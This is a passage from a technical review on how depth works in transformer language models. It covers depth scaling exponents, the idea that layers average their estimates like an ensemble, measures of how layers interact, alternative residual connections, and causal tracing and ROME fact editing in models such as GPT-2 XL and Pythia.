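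Depth is hard to separate from width in these data because the larger models were both deeper and wider. Depth grew roughly as width m to the power 0.67, so a depth term with an exponent of 1.2 falls as about m⁻⁰·⁸, close to the width term's m⁻⁰·⁹⁸. The fit can separate the two terms only because some models depart from this trend, which probably explains why the uncertainty is so much larger for depth than for data.

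Evidence from other model families is still inconclusive. In *Neural Scaling Universality*, Liu and Gore (2026) fitted the formula to Pythia models with the depth exponent fixed at 1. It agreed with the data, but this part of the fit estimated three coefficients from only six models. Liu and Gore acknowledge that the Pythia evidence on width and depth is less conclusive. In another family, Farseer, width is exactly proportional to depth, so no fit can separate their effects.

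Another approach is to find the best shape for a fixed number of parameters. If the width and depth exponents are both 1, the best depth should grow as the cube root of the number of parameters. Sun, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *The Model Shape Behind Scaling Laws*, trained small language models in 152 shapes, with 0.3 to 50 million parameters, and found that the preferred depth grew as the number of parameters to the power 0.46. In the formula above, this would make the depth exponent only about 0.6 times the width exponent. The result applies to one training recipe and to models far smaller than most in use, but it is a reason not to treat the exponents as known to be equal.

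Even with an exponent of exactly 1, depth would account for a modest part of the loss. Liu and Gore calculate that with an optimally divided computing budget, the avoidable loss splits between data, width and depth in the ratio 3:2:1. Doubling the depth alone would halve depth's sixth of the avoidable loss, reducing the total by about 8%. The lay summary of *Inverse Depth Scaling From Most Layers Being Similar* compares the layers to a committee of similar experts rather than a chain of specialists.

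### Learning from a smooth or a random teacher

To see which process produces which exponent, Liu and colleagues trained small residual networks, the students, to reproduce the outputs of a deeper one, the teacher. The teacher had 128 blocks and the students had between 6 and 48. All had a width of 32, so width could not limit the students, and they contained only MLPs, without attention. The researchers did not train the teachers. They set their weights at random, in one of two ways:

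- With tied weights, all 128 blocks of the teacher were identical, so its state followed a smooth curve.
- With independent weights, every block was different, so the state moved more like a random walk.

Students of the independent teachers had a depth exponent close to 1 in every condition. With tied weights, the exponent rose from about 1 early in training to about 3 at the end, as the derivation predicts for a smooth process. It reached 3 only when the teacher's output probabilities were fairly spread out, and stayed near 1 when almost all the probability was on a few outputs. In the latter case, the students' losses were still falling even after the researchers doubled the training to 80,000 steps.

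They also gave each student block two MLPs, the first of which estimates the state halfway through the step, so that the student could take each step more accurately. This should help only if there is a smooth curve to follow. The exponent rose to about 4 for tied teachers and stayed at about 1 for independent ones, which supports the distinction between the two processes.

The students of independent teachers also resembled the language models in other ways. Their blocks turned the state by similar amounts, deeper students turned it less per block, and neighbouring writes were almost perpendicular. This similarity and the exponent are the main argument for averaging in language models. But the writes of students with tied teachers were also far from parallel, although more closely aligned than those of the other students. The angles between neighbouring writes are therefore not a very reliable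 sign of averaging.

A more serious difficulty is that language models usually learn sharply peaked probabilities, since only a few tokens can plausibly come next in most contexts. Even a smooth teacher gave an exponent of about 1 under this condition. Liu and colleagues reply that they are interested in the loss after training has converged, and that their formula assigns the effects of limited training to the D term. That separation is valid only if limited training raises the loss of deep and shallow models equally. In the experiment with peaked targets, incomplete training changed the depth exponent, so the Chinchilla result could still come from a smooth process that was poorly trained.

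Neither teacher had a hierarchy of abstractions for the students to learn. The experiment therefore shows how to distinguish a smooth process from averaging in a simple network, but not what the loss and the angles look like when layers work compositionally.

### How attention can produce an ensemble

Liu and colleagues did not explain why layers would come to make similar estimates with different errors. In *Emergent Inverse-Depth Scaling From Nonlinearity in Attention* (October 2026), Peng, Liu and colleagues suggest that the cause is the softmax in attention, which lets every layer pick out the relevant tokens directly.

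The models receive a series of examples, each an input vector with a numerical label, followed by a test input without a label. In the easy task, the model can predict the test input's label by copying the label of the closest example. In the difficult task, it has to average the labels of the two closest examples. Both tasks resemble the second step of an induction head.

Peng and colleagues compared ordinary attention with linear attention, which uses the raw scores without a softmax and therefore can't completely ignore irrelevant examples. On the easy task, one layer of ordinary attention was enough, while linear attention improved gradually with depth. On the difficult task, linear attention stopped improving after one or two layers, but ordinary attention continued to improve. The avoidable part of ordinary attention's loss fell roughly as 1/ℓ for every data distribution tested. In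 one of these settings, the loss levelled off at 23.1 with linear attention and 1.27 with ordinary attention.

To explain the pattern, Peng and colleagues split the loss into two parts. Let eᵢ be the error of layer i's own prediction, A the average of eᵢ² over layers and C the average of eᵢeⱼ over all pairs of different layers. The model's prediction is the average of the layers' predictions. Squaring its error gives ℓ terms of the first kind and ℓ(ℓ − 1) of the second, all divided by ℓ², so

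loss = A/ℓ + C(ℓ − 1)/ℓ = C + (A − C)/ℓ

C is the error that the layers share, which averaging can't remove, and A − C measures how much they disagree. If A = 5 and C = 1, the loss is 2 with four layers and 1.25 with sixteen, and it can't fall below 1. The same relationship holds for any ensemble with correlated errors. In the difficult task, the layers share an error because a softmax can't easily give exactly half the attention to each of two examples and none to the rest.

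The equation holds for any errors, so it does not by itself predict that loss falls as 1/ℓ. Peng and colleagues point out that A and C could change with depth, so they had to measure both. In their models, A − C and C approached constants as depth increased. C rose toward its constant, and the remaining gap also shrank roughly as 1/ℓ. The layers of deeper models therefore shared slightly more error, which cancelled part of the benefit of averaging.

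The extra layers helped mostly on difficult examples. Peng and colleagues compared models with 1 and 256 layers on 10,240 new sets of examples. The single-layer model did slightly better on the sets that were easiest for it, but made much larger errors on the hardest ones. A single rule for finding matches can fit some sets very well, but a model with many different rules is more likely to have one that works.

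### What happens when the layers can build on each other?

The main model is a parallel ensemble by construction. It keeps the inputs used for matching separate from the labels, and no layer changes the examples that later layers read, so no layer can use another's result. With 256 layers, it is equivalent to a single attention layer with 256 heads, apart from the scaling of the output. The experiment shows that softmax attention can make the members of an ensemble useful to each other, but not that a model will form an ensemble when its layers are free to do something else.

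Peng and colleagues then relaxed these restrictions one at a time. When they gave each layer its own value matrix, the loss on the difficult task still fell roughly as 1/ℓ beyond a moderate depth, but the layers still worked in parallel. When they put inputs and labels into one stream, so that each layer read what the previous ones had written, they saw a similar trend. They treat this as a sign of the same behaviour at the depths they could test, but do not claim that it continues at greater depths.

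For the single-stream model, each layer's "prediction" is defined as the starting output plus ℓ times what that layer adds, where ℓ is the number of layers. The average of these predictions equals the model's output whatever the layers add. The loss therefore splits exactly into shared and divided parts even if every layer depends on the one before, so the split is not evidence that the layers work independently.

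In the third and most informative change, Peng and colleagues let the examples exchange information between layers, with a learned number controlling how much. The loss still showed signs of falling as 1/ℓ when the target was the average of two labels, but when the target was the average of sixteen, it quickly levelled off and further layers did not help.

The learned attention patterns explain the difference. With two labels, each example attended almost entirely to itself, so the new connections added almost no information and the model remained close to a parallel ensemble. With sixteen labels, about 90% of the pattern was uniform mixing across all the examples. This let the model subtract a common background from its attention, and a few layers were enough to reach a low loss. With the original fixed examples, the same type of target had given exponents of 0.79 to 0.88. In this case,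 the models stopped using additional layers for averaging once the layers could usefully build on each other.

Peng and colleagues argue that the two-label case is closer to language, where a prediction often depends on a few relevant tokens. This is plausible for copying a name or completing a phrase. It is unclear whether it also holds for tasks with several dependent steps, because none of their tasks have such steps. They say that the mechanism may not operate in full language models, and that it may not be the dominant one if it does.

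### From an exponent to a mechanism

Several mechanisms can produce an exponent near 1. Bordelon, Letey and Pehlevan (2025), in *Theory of Scaling Laws for In-Context Regression*, studied linear attention on a task like the easy one and found that each layer carried out one step of gradient descent on the examples. Each step removes a fraction of the remaining error, and the fraction is larger in directions where the inputs vary more. If a layer removes half of the error in one direction and 1% in another, ten layers leave about 0.1% of the error in the first direction and 90% in the second. The total error over many directions can fall as a power of depth, with an exponent that depends on the data.

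This is iterative refinement, and it doesn't average independent estimates. In the linear-attention models that Peng and colleagues trained on the easy task, the measured exponents ranged from 1.12 to 3.31, depending on the data. The lowest is well within the uncertainty of the Chinchilla fit. Liu and Gore hypothesize that real language models have fixed exponents that don't depend on such details, but they note that most existing theories trace the exponents to patterns in the data.

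Liu and colleagues did not derive the loss formula from first principles, and they say they can't rigorously exclude other mechanisms with the same exponent and similar behaviour in the residual stream. Experiments that intervene on the layers also provide evidence against the simplest version of averaging, in which each layer makes an independent estimate. In Llama 3.1 70B, for example, skipping an early layer considerably changed what later layers wrote, whereas independent estimates would have stayed the same.

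They propose a weaker form of composition that could fit all these findings. The layers may form groups that do different jobs, with averaging among the layers within each group. A deeper model would then have larger groups rather than more of them. As an illustration, they traced one factual statement through Pythia-12B and found two groups of layers that seemed to play different roles.

The exponent is the same for this arrangement as for a single large ensemble. Suppose a model has k groups of ℓ/k layers that must work in sequence. Averaging leaves each group with a squared error of kσ²/ℓ. If the groups' errors are unrelated and later groups neither enlarge nor correct earlier errors, the total is k²σ²/ℓ. This total halves when the number of layers doubles, whether k is 1 or 10. Changing k changes only the coefficient, and nobody knows in advance what the coefficient should be. Extra layers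 could therefore help mainly by averaging, even in a model whose predictions depend on a chain of ten different steps.

The loss is also an average over all kinds of text, so a computation that matters only occasionally can have little effect on it. If one token in a thousand needed a long chain of layers, and failing to compute it added 2 to the loss on that token, the average would rise by 0.002. For a model with a loss of 2.5, the typical error of the Chinchilla fit is about 0.01, five times as much. Similarly, Liu suggests in *Neural Scaling Laws Trilogy* that when two models have the same loss, the wider one might be better at recalling knowledge and the deeper one at reasoning.

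## Do layers compute anything that needs several of them together?

Kim and Lim used connected components to measure whether the layers of a particular model rely on each other, since the rate at which loss falls with depth doesn't show this. A connected component is the part of the last layer's write that appears only when every layer in a chosen set runs. They studied five Pythia models with 410 million to 6.9 billion parameters, OLMo 1B, and Amber 7B. All seven models have public checkpoints from earlier in training, so Kim and Lim could track how the components changed.

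### Interaction during training

Kim and Lim took every window of two to six adjacent layers, and divided the length of each connected component by the length of the last layer's actual write. These are the averages for four of the models at the first and last checkpoints they measured:

| Model | Two layers, first | Two layers, last | Six layers, first | Six layers, last |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia 410M | 0.35 | 0.62 | 0.02 | 0.98 |
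| Pythia 6.9B | 0.30 | 0.54 | 0.02 | 1.40 |
| OLMo 1B | 0.39 | 0.80 | 0.07 | 1.08 |
| Amber 7B | 0.30 | 0.52 | 0.03 | 0.37 |

The ratio rose in all seven models and for every window size. Pairs of layers already interact before training, because a layer with random weights responds to whatever the previous layer adds. In the Pythia models, training increased this pairwise interaction by less than a factor of two. Six-layer components were tiny before training and grew much more, about 64-fold in Pythia 6.9B.

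In Pythia 1.4B, the ratios stayed close to their starting values until the model had trained on about 2 billion tokens. The earliest OLMo checkpoint was saved after 4 billion tokens, so the table probably understates OLMo's growth. In Pythia 410M, the strongest interactions ended up in a band of layers in the early middle of the network. This agrees with the layer-skipping results for Llama, where the first half of the model had the larger effect on later writes.

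### Deleting the component

A large component could still be irrelevant to the model's predictions. To test this, Kim and Lim subtracted the component from the residual stream right after the last layer of the window and ran the remaining layers as usual. For comparison, they subtracted a random vector of the same length at the same place. Subtracting the component raised perplexity more than subtracting the random vector in all 35 combinations of model and window size.

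The size of the difference varied widely. For three layers of Pythia 6.9B, deleting the component multiplied perplexity by 809, compared with 2.0 for the random vector. For four layers of Amber 7B, the factors were 1.1 and 1.04. For six layers of Pythia 6.9B, they were 1,253 and 898, so most of the damage there could come from the vector's size rather than its direction. That component was on average 1.4 times as long as the layer's own write, and subtracting any vector that long is likely to disrupt later layers.

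For two layers, the deletion has a simple meaning. Without the connected component, the state after both layers is

x + f₁(x) + f₂(x)

For two neighbouring layers, the deletion makes both read the same input, as if they ran in parallel. This multiplied perplexity by 6.6 in Pythia 6.9B and by 2.3 in Amber 7B, so at least some neighbouring layers depend on running in sequence. For larger windows, the resulting state is harder to interpret. With six layers, it combines 63 partial runs, some added and some subtracted, and running a subset of the layers would not normally produce it.

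The random vector is also a fairly weak control. The residual stream of Pythia 6.9B has 4,096 dimensions, and a random vector spreads its length over all of them, including many that later layers may hardly use. Almost any vector that a layer writes should matter more than a random one. A stronger control would delete a part of the layer's output that has the same length but does not depend on the other layers. The experiment shows that the components affect predictions, but not that they matter more than the rest of what the layers write.

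### Does a large component mean that six layers cooperate?

The ratio can exceed 1, so a value of 1.40 is not a share of the last layer's write. The ratio could also rise from small windows to large ones without any computation that specifically combines six layers. The six-layer component adds and subtracts 32 versions of the last layer's write, one for each selection of the five earlier layers. Suppose each version contains an irregular part, unrelated to the others, whose length is a fraction r of the normal write. These parts do not cancel, and the component's length is about r√32, or 5.7r, times that of the normal write. For a window of k layers, the factor is r√(2ᵏ⁻¹). Pythia 6.9B had ratios of 0.54, 0.66, 0.99 and 1.40 for three, four, five and six layers, which give r values of 0.27, 0.23, 0.25 and 0.25. An irregular part of about a quarter of the write would therefore produce almost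 the same rise.

This calculation means that a large six-layer component is weak evidence for a six-step computation, because it may largely reflect irregular responses to the artificial states of the partial runs. It doesn't show that the layers are independent, since even an irregular response depends on which earlier layers have run. In Amber 7B the ratio stayed between 0.32 and 0.37 for three to six layers, so the irregular part must be much smaller in that model.

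Part of the growth during training may also simply come from earlier layers writing more strongly relative to the stream. Kim and Lim correct for the size of the last layer's write but not for those of earlier layers. Stronger earlier writes would change the last layer's input more, so the components would grow even if the last layer had not learned to use the information. This would affect large windows most, because a component of many blocks shrinks fastest when all writes are small. The measurements also leave out distant layers, so they would miss a mechanism like an induction head if its two layers were far apart.

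Weak interaction doesn't make a layer dispensable. In Pythia 1B, layers 1 and 2 interacted less than any other adjacent pair, but removing them raised perplexity from 30.4 to 233.1. Removing the pair with the strongest interaction, layers 13 and 14, raised it only to 90.6. In Amber 7B, similarity between states was an unreliable guide to which layers could be removed. Removing the two adjacent layers with the most similar states gave a perplexity of 55.7, compared with 26.9 for the two with the least similar states.

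Kim and Lim do not establish what causes the growth. Interaction between layers may let a model learn harder functions, or it may appear because predicting the text takes several steps. They suggest varying the number of steps in a task, which other researchers have done.

### Do longer chains of reasoning use more layers?

*Do Transformers Use Their Depth Adaptively?* (Curth, Lawrence and colleagues, 2026) tests language models on short family stories with two to ten relationships. In a two-step story, Michael might have a son, John, who has a sister, Elizabeth. The model must complete the sentence "Therefore, Elizabeth is Michael's" with the single token "daughter", so it can't write out the intermediate steps.

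The researchers used the logit lens to find the layer at which the right answer became readable. In most of the smaller pretrained models, accuracy began to rise at the same layer for short and long stories, and it was poor for both. In some of the larger ones, including Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen2.5 7B, it began to rise several layers earlier for short stories. We would expect a difference in this direction if longer chains needed more layers. But an answer can also become readable late because the model is less certain of it, and accuracy was lower for longer stories.

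A second test traced how information moved between tokens. Curth and colleagues changed one relationship in a story, for example from "brother" to "father", so that the model's answer changed. They then reran the altered story, replacing the state at one layer and one token with the state from the original story. If replacing the state at the changed word restores the original answer, the information from that word has not yet moved to later tokens by that layer. If replacing it at the final token restores the answer, the final token already contains the information needed to produce it.

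In longer stories, information generally began to leave the changed word at an earlier layer. Curth and colleagues interpret this as the model using more layers to combine information across tokens. The information also reached the final token earlier on average in stories that originally contained only siblings, but not in stories with more varied relationships. Stories with more reasoning steps also contain more text, so the experiment can't fully separate the effects of the two.

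The evidence became clearer after Curth and colleagues finetuned GPT-2 and Pythia models on 1,000 stories. They compared full finetuning, which adjusts all the weights, with LoRA, which here made small adjustments to only the attention weights. With both methods, models started to combine information earlier and finished later when a chain was longer. Only the fully finetuned models also reached the right answer at later layers for longer chains.

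In specializing, the fully finetuned models lost their general ability to predict text and did worse on stories of 11 to 15 steps, longer than any in their training. The models finetuned with LoRA kept both abilities. Curth and colleagues suggest that a fully finetuned model may already use all its layers for the chains it trained on and have none left for longer ones. A pretrained model, by contrast, uses its early layers for other work, such as combining tokens into words.

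These results partly disagree with those of Csordás and colleagues, who found that harder problems did not shift the computation to deeper layers. Their tests averaged over all the tokens of an answer, which could hide a shift at a single token. The shift could also be small because a model can combine neighbouring relationships in pairs, then repeatedly pair the results. Ten relationships would then take four rounds, not ten times as many layers as one relationship. A modest shift in depth is therefore compatible with multi-step computation.

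### Growing a model layer by layer

If finetuning can make a model use more of its depth, many pretrained models may use little of theirs because of how they were trained rather than because of the residual connection. *Do Depth-Grown Models Overcome the Curse of Depth?* (ICLR 2026) tests this more directly. Its largest models all had 24 layers, 1.7 billion parameters and ordinary residual connections, but they were trained in different ways.

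The standard model had all 24 layers from the start. The others began with four layers, and after each stage of training the researchers inserted copies of four existing layers in the middle. The copies then changed as training continued. An existing method, MIDAS, copies a complete group of four layers. The researchers' version, LIDAS, copies the four layers closest to the centre, even if they belong to two different groups.

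| Measure | Standard training | MIDAS | LIDAS |
|---|---|---|---|
| Loss on new text (lower is better) | 1.96 | 1.97 | 1.96 |
| Factual questions without a source text | 18.61 | 18.50 | 19.08 |
| Mathematical word problems | 13.75 | 16.07 | 18.59 |
| Artificial reasoning tasks | 34.84 | 40.88 | 47.34 |

The grown models did better on reasoning at almost the same loss, and they trained faster because they had fewer layers for much of training. On one reasoning task, the standard model's intermediate predictions reached their final accuracy by layer 18, while the accuracy of the grown models' predictions kept rising until the last layer. Models with almost the same loss can therefore use depth quite differently, which is another reason not to infer a mechanism from the loss alone.

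The layers of the grown models formed groups with a repeating internal structure. Skipping the second layer of a group usually changed the third layer most. In the middle of the MIDAS model, the third layer of each group depended directly on the output of almost every earlier layer. Reversing four consecutive layers damaged the grown models badly, especially when the four spanned two groups. But swapping whole groups of four did relatively little damage, and less than it did in the standard model.

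Together, these results show that tolerance to swapping does not establish that layers are independent. The layers here depended strongly on others in their group, and the groups could change places because they did similar work. The results also show that ordinary residual connections do not force a model to leave its later layers nearly unused. The experiments covered only two model sizes, 360 million and 1.7 billion parameters, so it remains uncertain how much growing would help a much larger model.

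### Connections that let layers choose their inputs

Other researchers have changed the residual connection instead of the training method. In a standard transformer, every earlier write has a weight of 1 in the input to a later block. The block can learn to ignore some directions in the stream, but it can't give one earlier write more weight than another.

*Hyper-Connections* (Zhu, Huang and colleagues, 2024) replaced the single residual stream with several parallel copies, usually four. Each block reads a weighted sum of the copies and adds its output to each copy with a separate weight. A small matrix also mixes the copies between blocks. The model learns all these weights, and in the dynamic version they can vary from token to token.

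With two copies, for example, the first block might write only to copy A. The two blocks then run in sequence if the second block reads copy A, and effectively in parallel if it reads only copy B, because it then receives nothing from the first block. Intermediate weights give a mixture of the two, so training can adjust how much each block depends on the others.

Zhu and colleagues examined the weights in a trained model with 1 billion parameters. Blocks mostly used the outputs of nearby blocks and a few very early ones. Some attention parts contributed almost nothing to the MLP right after them, so the two worked nearly in parallel. The token embedding contributed to the input of most blocks but was almost absent from the final output. The model had therefore largely removed the direct path from the embedding to the output, which a standard residual connection always includes with a weight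 of 1.

Four copies lowered the loss of this model from 2.811 to 2.781. With only one copy, the learned weights did not help, and the loss was 2.819. The mixing between copies seems to matter most. When Xie and colleagues added the parts of the design one at a time in their own tests, the mixing matrix alone gave 0.022 of the total 0.027 reduction in loss. Their version, which restricts that matrix to keep large models stable, made training 6.7% slower.

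Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2026) argue in *Attention Residuals* that adding layer outputs with fixed weights of 1 dilutes each layer's contribution as depth increases. They instead use a softmax to weight the earlier outputs in each block's input, much as an attention head weights earlier tokens. If three earlier outputs have scores of 2, 0 and 0, the block's input contains 79% of the first and about 11% of each of the others. A block late in the network can thus receive one early output almost unchanged.

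Keeping every earlier output takes a lot of memory, so large models use a block version that adds up the outputs within each group of layers, and later layers select among the totals. In *AliceAI-Foundation-80B-A3B-Base*, each group covers four transformer layers. *Depth Memory* (González-Martínez, Nazari and colleagues, 2026) treats all these designs as ways of storing and retrieving information across layers. The paper's own design keeps the ordinary stream and adds a separate memory of fixed size. In models of 400 million and 1.5 billion parameters, this design had lower perplexity than standard connections, attention residuals and the restricted hyper-connections.

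### Does a different connection make depth more useful?

In *DepthBench*, Wang, Huang and colleagues (2026) compared ten designs under the same conditions. They trained models with about 400 million parameters on 8 billion tokens and chose the best learning rate for each design. The models ranged from 16 wide layers to 70 narrow ones. The number of parameters stayed nearly the same, so deeper models were always narrower.

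Wang and colleagues also skipped and swapped layers in the 32-layer models, excluding the first quarter of the layers because early layers are important in almost every design. In each test, they counted the pairs of layers that interacted strongly. A pair qualified in the skipping test if removing the earlier layer changed what the later one added to the residual stream by more than 45%, and in the swapping test if exchanging the two layers changed the loss by more than 15%.

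| Connection | Loss with 16 layers | Loss with 32 layers | Strong effect of skipping | Strong effect of swapping |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 2.759 | 2.782 | 1% of pairs | 8% of pairs |
| Hyper-connections | 2.729 | 2.699 | 7% | 35% |
| Attention residuals | 2.751 | 2.718 | 16% | 46% |

The deeper and narrower models were worse with standard connections but better with hyper-connections and full attention residuals, where the improvement continued up to 70 layers. Most designs that changed only the normalization behaved more like the standard one. With standard connections, additional layers may still help at this size, but by less than the lost width hurts.

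The figure of 1% can be consistent with the strong interactions that Kim and Lim found in similar models, because a standard transformer can have strong interactions in its early layers and weak ones later. Both studies measure the same ratio for adjacent layers, and the average for pairs in the Pythia models was above 0.5. But about 92% of the pairs DepthBench counts are not adjacent, and it leaves out the early layers, where interaction was strongest in Pythia 410M.

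Some of the increase with the new connections is probably mechanical. If a layer's input consists mainly of two earlier outputs, removing one of them necessarily changes that input a lot. The lower losses are better evidence that the additional interaction is useful. Even so, removing a single later layer from the model with hyper-connections usually did only modest damage to its performance on a set of science questions, much as in the standard model.

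The benefit is also less certain for the versions that large models use. DeepSeek-V4 has the restricted hyper-connections, and Kimi K3, from the company Moonshot AI, uses block attention residuals. Both versions had good losses in DepthBench but did not improve consistently with depth. For block attention residuals, the best loss was 2.715 with 20 layers, and it rose to 2.730 with 32. Wang and colleagues suggest an explanation for each:

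- In the block version of attention residuals, the layers before the end of the first group almost ignored each other's outputs and kept reading the token embedding. With 32 layers, this affected the first eight, a quarter of the model.
- In the restricted hyper-connections, repeated mixing makes the parallel copies more alike. Suppose each of two copies keeps 90% of itself and takes 10% from the other at every block. The difference between them shrinks by a factor of 0.8 each time, and after the 64 blocks of a 32-layer model almost nothing is left. The copies then no longer offer separate routes for earlier information.

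At 1.6 billion parameters, full attention residuals still benefited from greater depth, but unrestricted hyper-connections no longer showed a clear trend, possibly because they need more careful tuning. Increasing the number of layers from 16 to 70, with the same number of parameters, raised the computation needed to process a 4,096-token text by almost half and more than doubled the memory for stored keys and values.

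Growing a model can thus improve its use of depth without changing the connections. But when researchers train all the layers together, as usual, the fixed sum seems to make it harder for later layers to compute something distinct.

### How layers can interact and still average

Strong interaction between layers rules out only the strictest version of the idea that additional layers help mainly by averaging, in which the layers are fully independent. For the loss to fall as 1/ℓ, the layers' errors only need to be unrelated to each other, so removing one layer can still change the errors of the others.

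Suppose every layer writes a small part of the right answer plus an error. The error makes up nine-tenths of the write's squared length and depends erratically on the state the layer receives. If we skip the previous layer, an unrelated error of the same length replaces the original one. The squared length of this change is 2 × 0.9 = 1.8 times that of the original write, so the change is about 1.34 times as long as the write. This is a stronger interaction than the average for adjacent pairs in any of Kim and Lim's models. When no layer is skipped, however, the errors of different layers are still unrelated and partly cancel, and doubling the number of layers still halves the squared error.

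A connected component shows how the layers of one finished model depend on each other, whereas the depth exponent describes how much better another model with more layers would be. In the arrangement Liu and colleagues propose, groups of layers could depend on each other's results even though the layers within each group average out their errors.

Weak interaction between layers does not prove that they work by averaging. An added layer that hardly interacts with its neighbours might improve the model by storing facts that no other layer contains, rather than by cancelling errors.

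## Can a computation be located in a layer, or only along a path?

When researchers say that layer 15 of a model holds a fact, they could mean four different things. The model may be unable to produce the fact without the layer. The layer may be enough to produce it even when we disrupt the rest of the model. The state after the layer may contain the fact, whichever layer wrote it. Or the layer may be the best place to change the fact. Each claim needs its own test:

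| Claim | Test | What a positive result leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| The layer is necessary | Remove its write and see whether the behaviour fails | The removal may have disrupted later layers in other ways |
| The layer is sufficient | Keep it intact and disrupt everything else | Other layers may be able to do the same |
| The state after it carries the information | Copy this state into a run that lacks the information | An earlier layer may have written it |
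| It is the best place to make a change | Edit different layers and compare the results | The original computation may happen elsewhere |

Suppose layer 5 writes "Seattle" into the residual stream after reading "Space Needle", and layer 8 writes it only if it is missing. Layer 5 is then sufficient for the answer but not necessary. The states after layers 6 and 7 carry the answer, although neither layer helped produce it. An edit that makes layer 10 write "Paris" strongly enough could change the answer, even though layer 10 did not contribute to it before. Experiments on language models have found cases of all three kinds.

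### Tracing a fact about the Space Needle

Causal tracing tests what the state at a particular layer and token carries. Meng, Bau and colleagues (2022), in *Locating and Editing Factual Associations in GPT*, used it to find out where GPT-2 XL, a model with 48 layers, recalls facts such as the location of the Space Needle, a tower in Seattle. The method compares three runs:

1. In the clean run, the model reads "The Space Needle is in downtown" and predicts "Seattle". The researchers save the state at every layer and token.
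2. In the corrupted run, they add random noise to the embeddings of the subject's tokens, so the model usually gets the answer wrong.
3. In the restored run, they keep the noise but replace the state at one token, after one layer, with the saved clean state. The later layers then run as usual.

The effect of a state is the increase in the probability of "Seattle" from the second run to the third. Over 1,000 facts, the noise lowered the probability of the right answer by 18.6 percentage points on average. Restoring a single state, at the last token of the subject after layer 15, recovered 8.7 points, nearly half of the loss. States in the upper layers at the last token of the prompt also had strong effects, which is less surprising because the model makes its prediction there.

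A strong effect from restoring a state doesn't show which layer retrieves the fact. If layer 15 alone turned "Space Needle" into "Seattle", restoring the state after layer 5 could bring back the prediction by giving layer 15 the name, and restoring the state after layer 25 could do so by supplying the answer. To separate these cases, Meng and colleagues fixed the MLP outputs at the restored token to their values from the corrupted run. States in the lowest layers then lost their effect, while higher states kept most of theirs. Fixing the attention outputs instead made no similar difference. This is good evidence that middle-layer MLPs help retrieve the fact while the model processes the end of the subject's name.

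The evidence, though, points to a range of layers rather than a single layer. Restoring the output of one MLP usually has little effect, so researchers restore the MLP outputs of several neighbouring layers together. With a window of ten layers, even a single decisive layer would affect the results for ten neighbouring windows. Meng and colleagues conjectured that any of the middle MLPs could store any given fact equally well.

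The general pattern also appears in newer models. *Knowledge Editing for Masked Diffusion Language Models* (2026) found the same two sites in all four models it traced, with MLPs having the larger effect at the early site and attention at the late one. The early peak was weaker in the masked diffusion models, which suggests that recall is spread over more layers or tokens in those models. *Circuit-Diff* (2026) repeated the tracing on Gemma-2-2B and chose layers 3 to 10 for its edits because the effects of disabling MLPs and disabling attention differed most there.

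### The same trace in Pythia-12B

Liu and colleagues used causal tracing to look for the groups of layers they proposed in their account of averaging. They tested the Space Needle sentence on six Pythia models, but only the largest gave a usable result, because the others assigned almost no probability to "Seattle" even without noise.

In Pythia-12B, which has 36 layers, restoring the state at a single token brought back much of the probability of "Seattle" in two groups of layers. In the earlier group, this worked at any one of the three subject tokens, and in the later group it worked at "downtown". Within each group, the recovered probability rose and fell from layer to layer without a clear trend.

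The researchers argue that if one layer did all the retrieval, restoring any later state should recover the answer equally well, since the information would remain in the stream. They therefore interpret the fluctuations as a sign that several layers make noisy, overlapping estimates. But later attention layers can mix content from the surrounding corrupted tokens back into the restored token, and the amount could vary from layer to layer even if a single layer retrieved the fact. The test also used one sentence and one random draw of noise, and it restored whole states, which contain the writes of all earlier layers. Restoring or removing individual writes within a group would test more directly whether they overlap.

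Liu and colleagues also compared their result with published traces of three other models and found that the groups covered roughly the same fraction of each model's depth. Their account predicts this, but the same pattern would appear if a single process took smaller steps in deeper models.

### Does tracing show where to edit?

If middle MLPs store facts, changing their weights should change the facts. Meng and colleagues developed Rank-One Model Editing (ROME) to do this. ROME treats the second weight matrix of an MLP as a lookup table. The key is the activity that a subject such as "Space Needle" produces inside the MLP, and the value is the MLP's output. ROME searches for an output that would make the model answer "Paris" when asked where the Space Needle is. It then changes the matrix so that the key produces this output, while disturbing the table's other entries as little as possible.

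In a test on 10,000 facts, ROME changed the answer to the edited question in 99.8% of cases. Ordinary finetuning of one layer did so in 99.6%, so ROME's success rate alone is weak evidence of where the facts were stored. Meng and colleagues put more weight on whether an edit carried over to rephrased questions without changing unrelated facts.

In *Does Localization Inform Editing?*, Hase, Bansal and colleagues (2023) compared tracing and editing for each fact separately. They traced 652 facts that GPT-J, a 28-layer model, already got right, and edited each one at several different layers. They mainly measured how much an edit raised the probability of the new answer, as a fraction of the largest possible increase. For example, a rise from 0.02 to 0.51 counts as 50%.

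If tracing identified the right place to edit, edits should have worked better at layers with a larger tracing effect for that fact. The correlation between tracing effect and edit success was slightly negative (−0.13) at layer 6, ROME's default for this model, and close to zero at most other layers. The choice of layer explained 94.7% of the variation in success, and adding the tracing effect raised this to 94.8%.

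Part of this result may come from ROME's average score being above 96% at every layer tested except the last, which leaves little variation for tracing to explain. Much of the 94.7% probably comes from the difference between the last layer and the others. But Hase and colleagues also tried other editing methods and other goals, such as erasing or strengthening a fact. In these tests, the choice of layer explained 58.5% of the variation on average, and tracing never added more than 3.2 percentage points. Tracing added the most when the edit had to produce the right answer from a noisy subject, as in tracing itself, but the choice of layer still explained far more of the variation.

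Their explanation is that many layers could store a given fact, although only some do. An edit at one layer can then override what the model has accumulated at others. This agrees with the conjecture that the middle MLPs are interchangeable, but it means a successful edit is not evidence that the edited layer originally stored the fact. Tracing can still be right about where the model carries the information. It also helped show which token matters, since on average ROME works better at the last token of the subject than at other tokens.

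### Why removing a component can do little harm

Removing a component can understate how much a model relies on it, because later components may respond to the removal and restore part of what the model lost. This is called self-repair. To measure it, we need to distinguish two effects. A component's direct effect is what its output contributes to the logit of the predicted token when nothing else changes. Its total effect is the change in that logit when we remove the component and let all later ones respond.

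In *The Hydra Effect*, McGrath, Rahtz and colleagues (2023) measured both the total and direct effects of replacing one attention layer's write with its write from an unrelated prompt. They used 1,209 factual prompts and a 32-layer model with 7 billion parameters. For most layers, the total effect was smaller than the direct effect, though we might expect it to be at least as large, since the change could also disrupt later layers. In one example, when they replaced the write of attention layer 18, layer 20 contributed much more to the answer than before, while most other attention layers hardly changed.

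The response was strongest in the middle layers, where it restored about 70% of the lost logit. At that rate, removing a layer that directly contributes 2 logits would lower the output logit by only about 0.6. Ranking layers by the damage from removing them would therefore greatly underestimate that layer's role in the original computation. It could also overestimate a layer's role, because removing an early layer had a large total effect even though its direct effect was close to zero.

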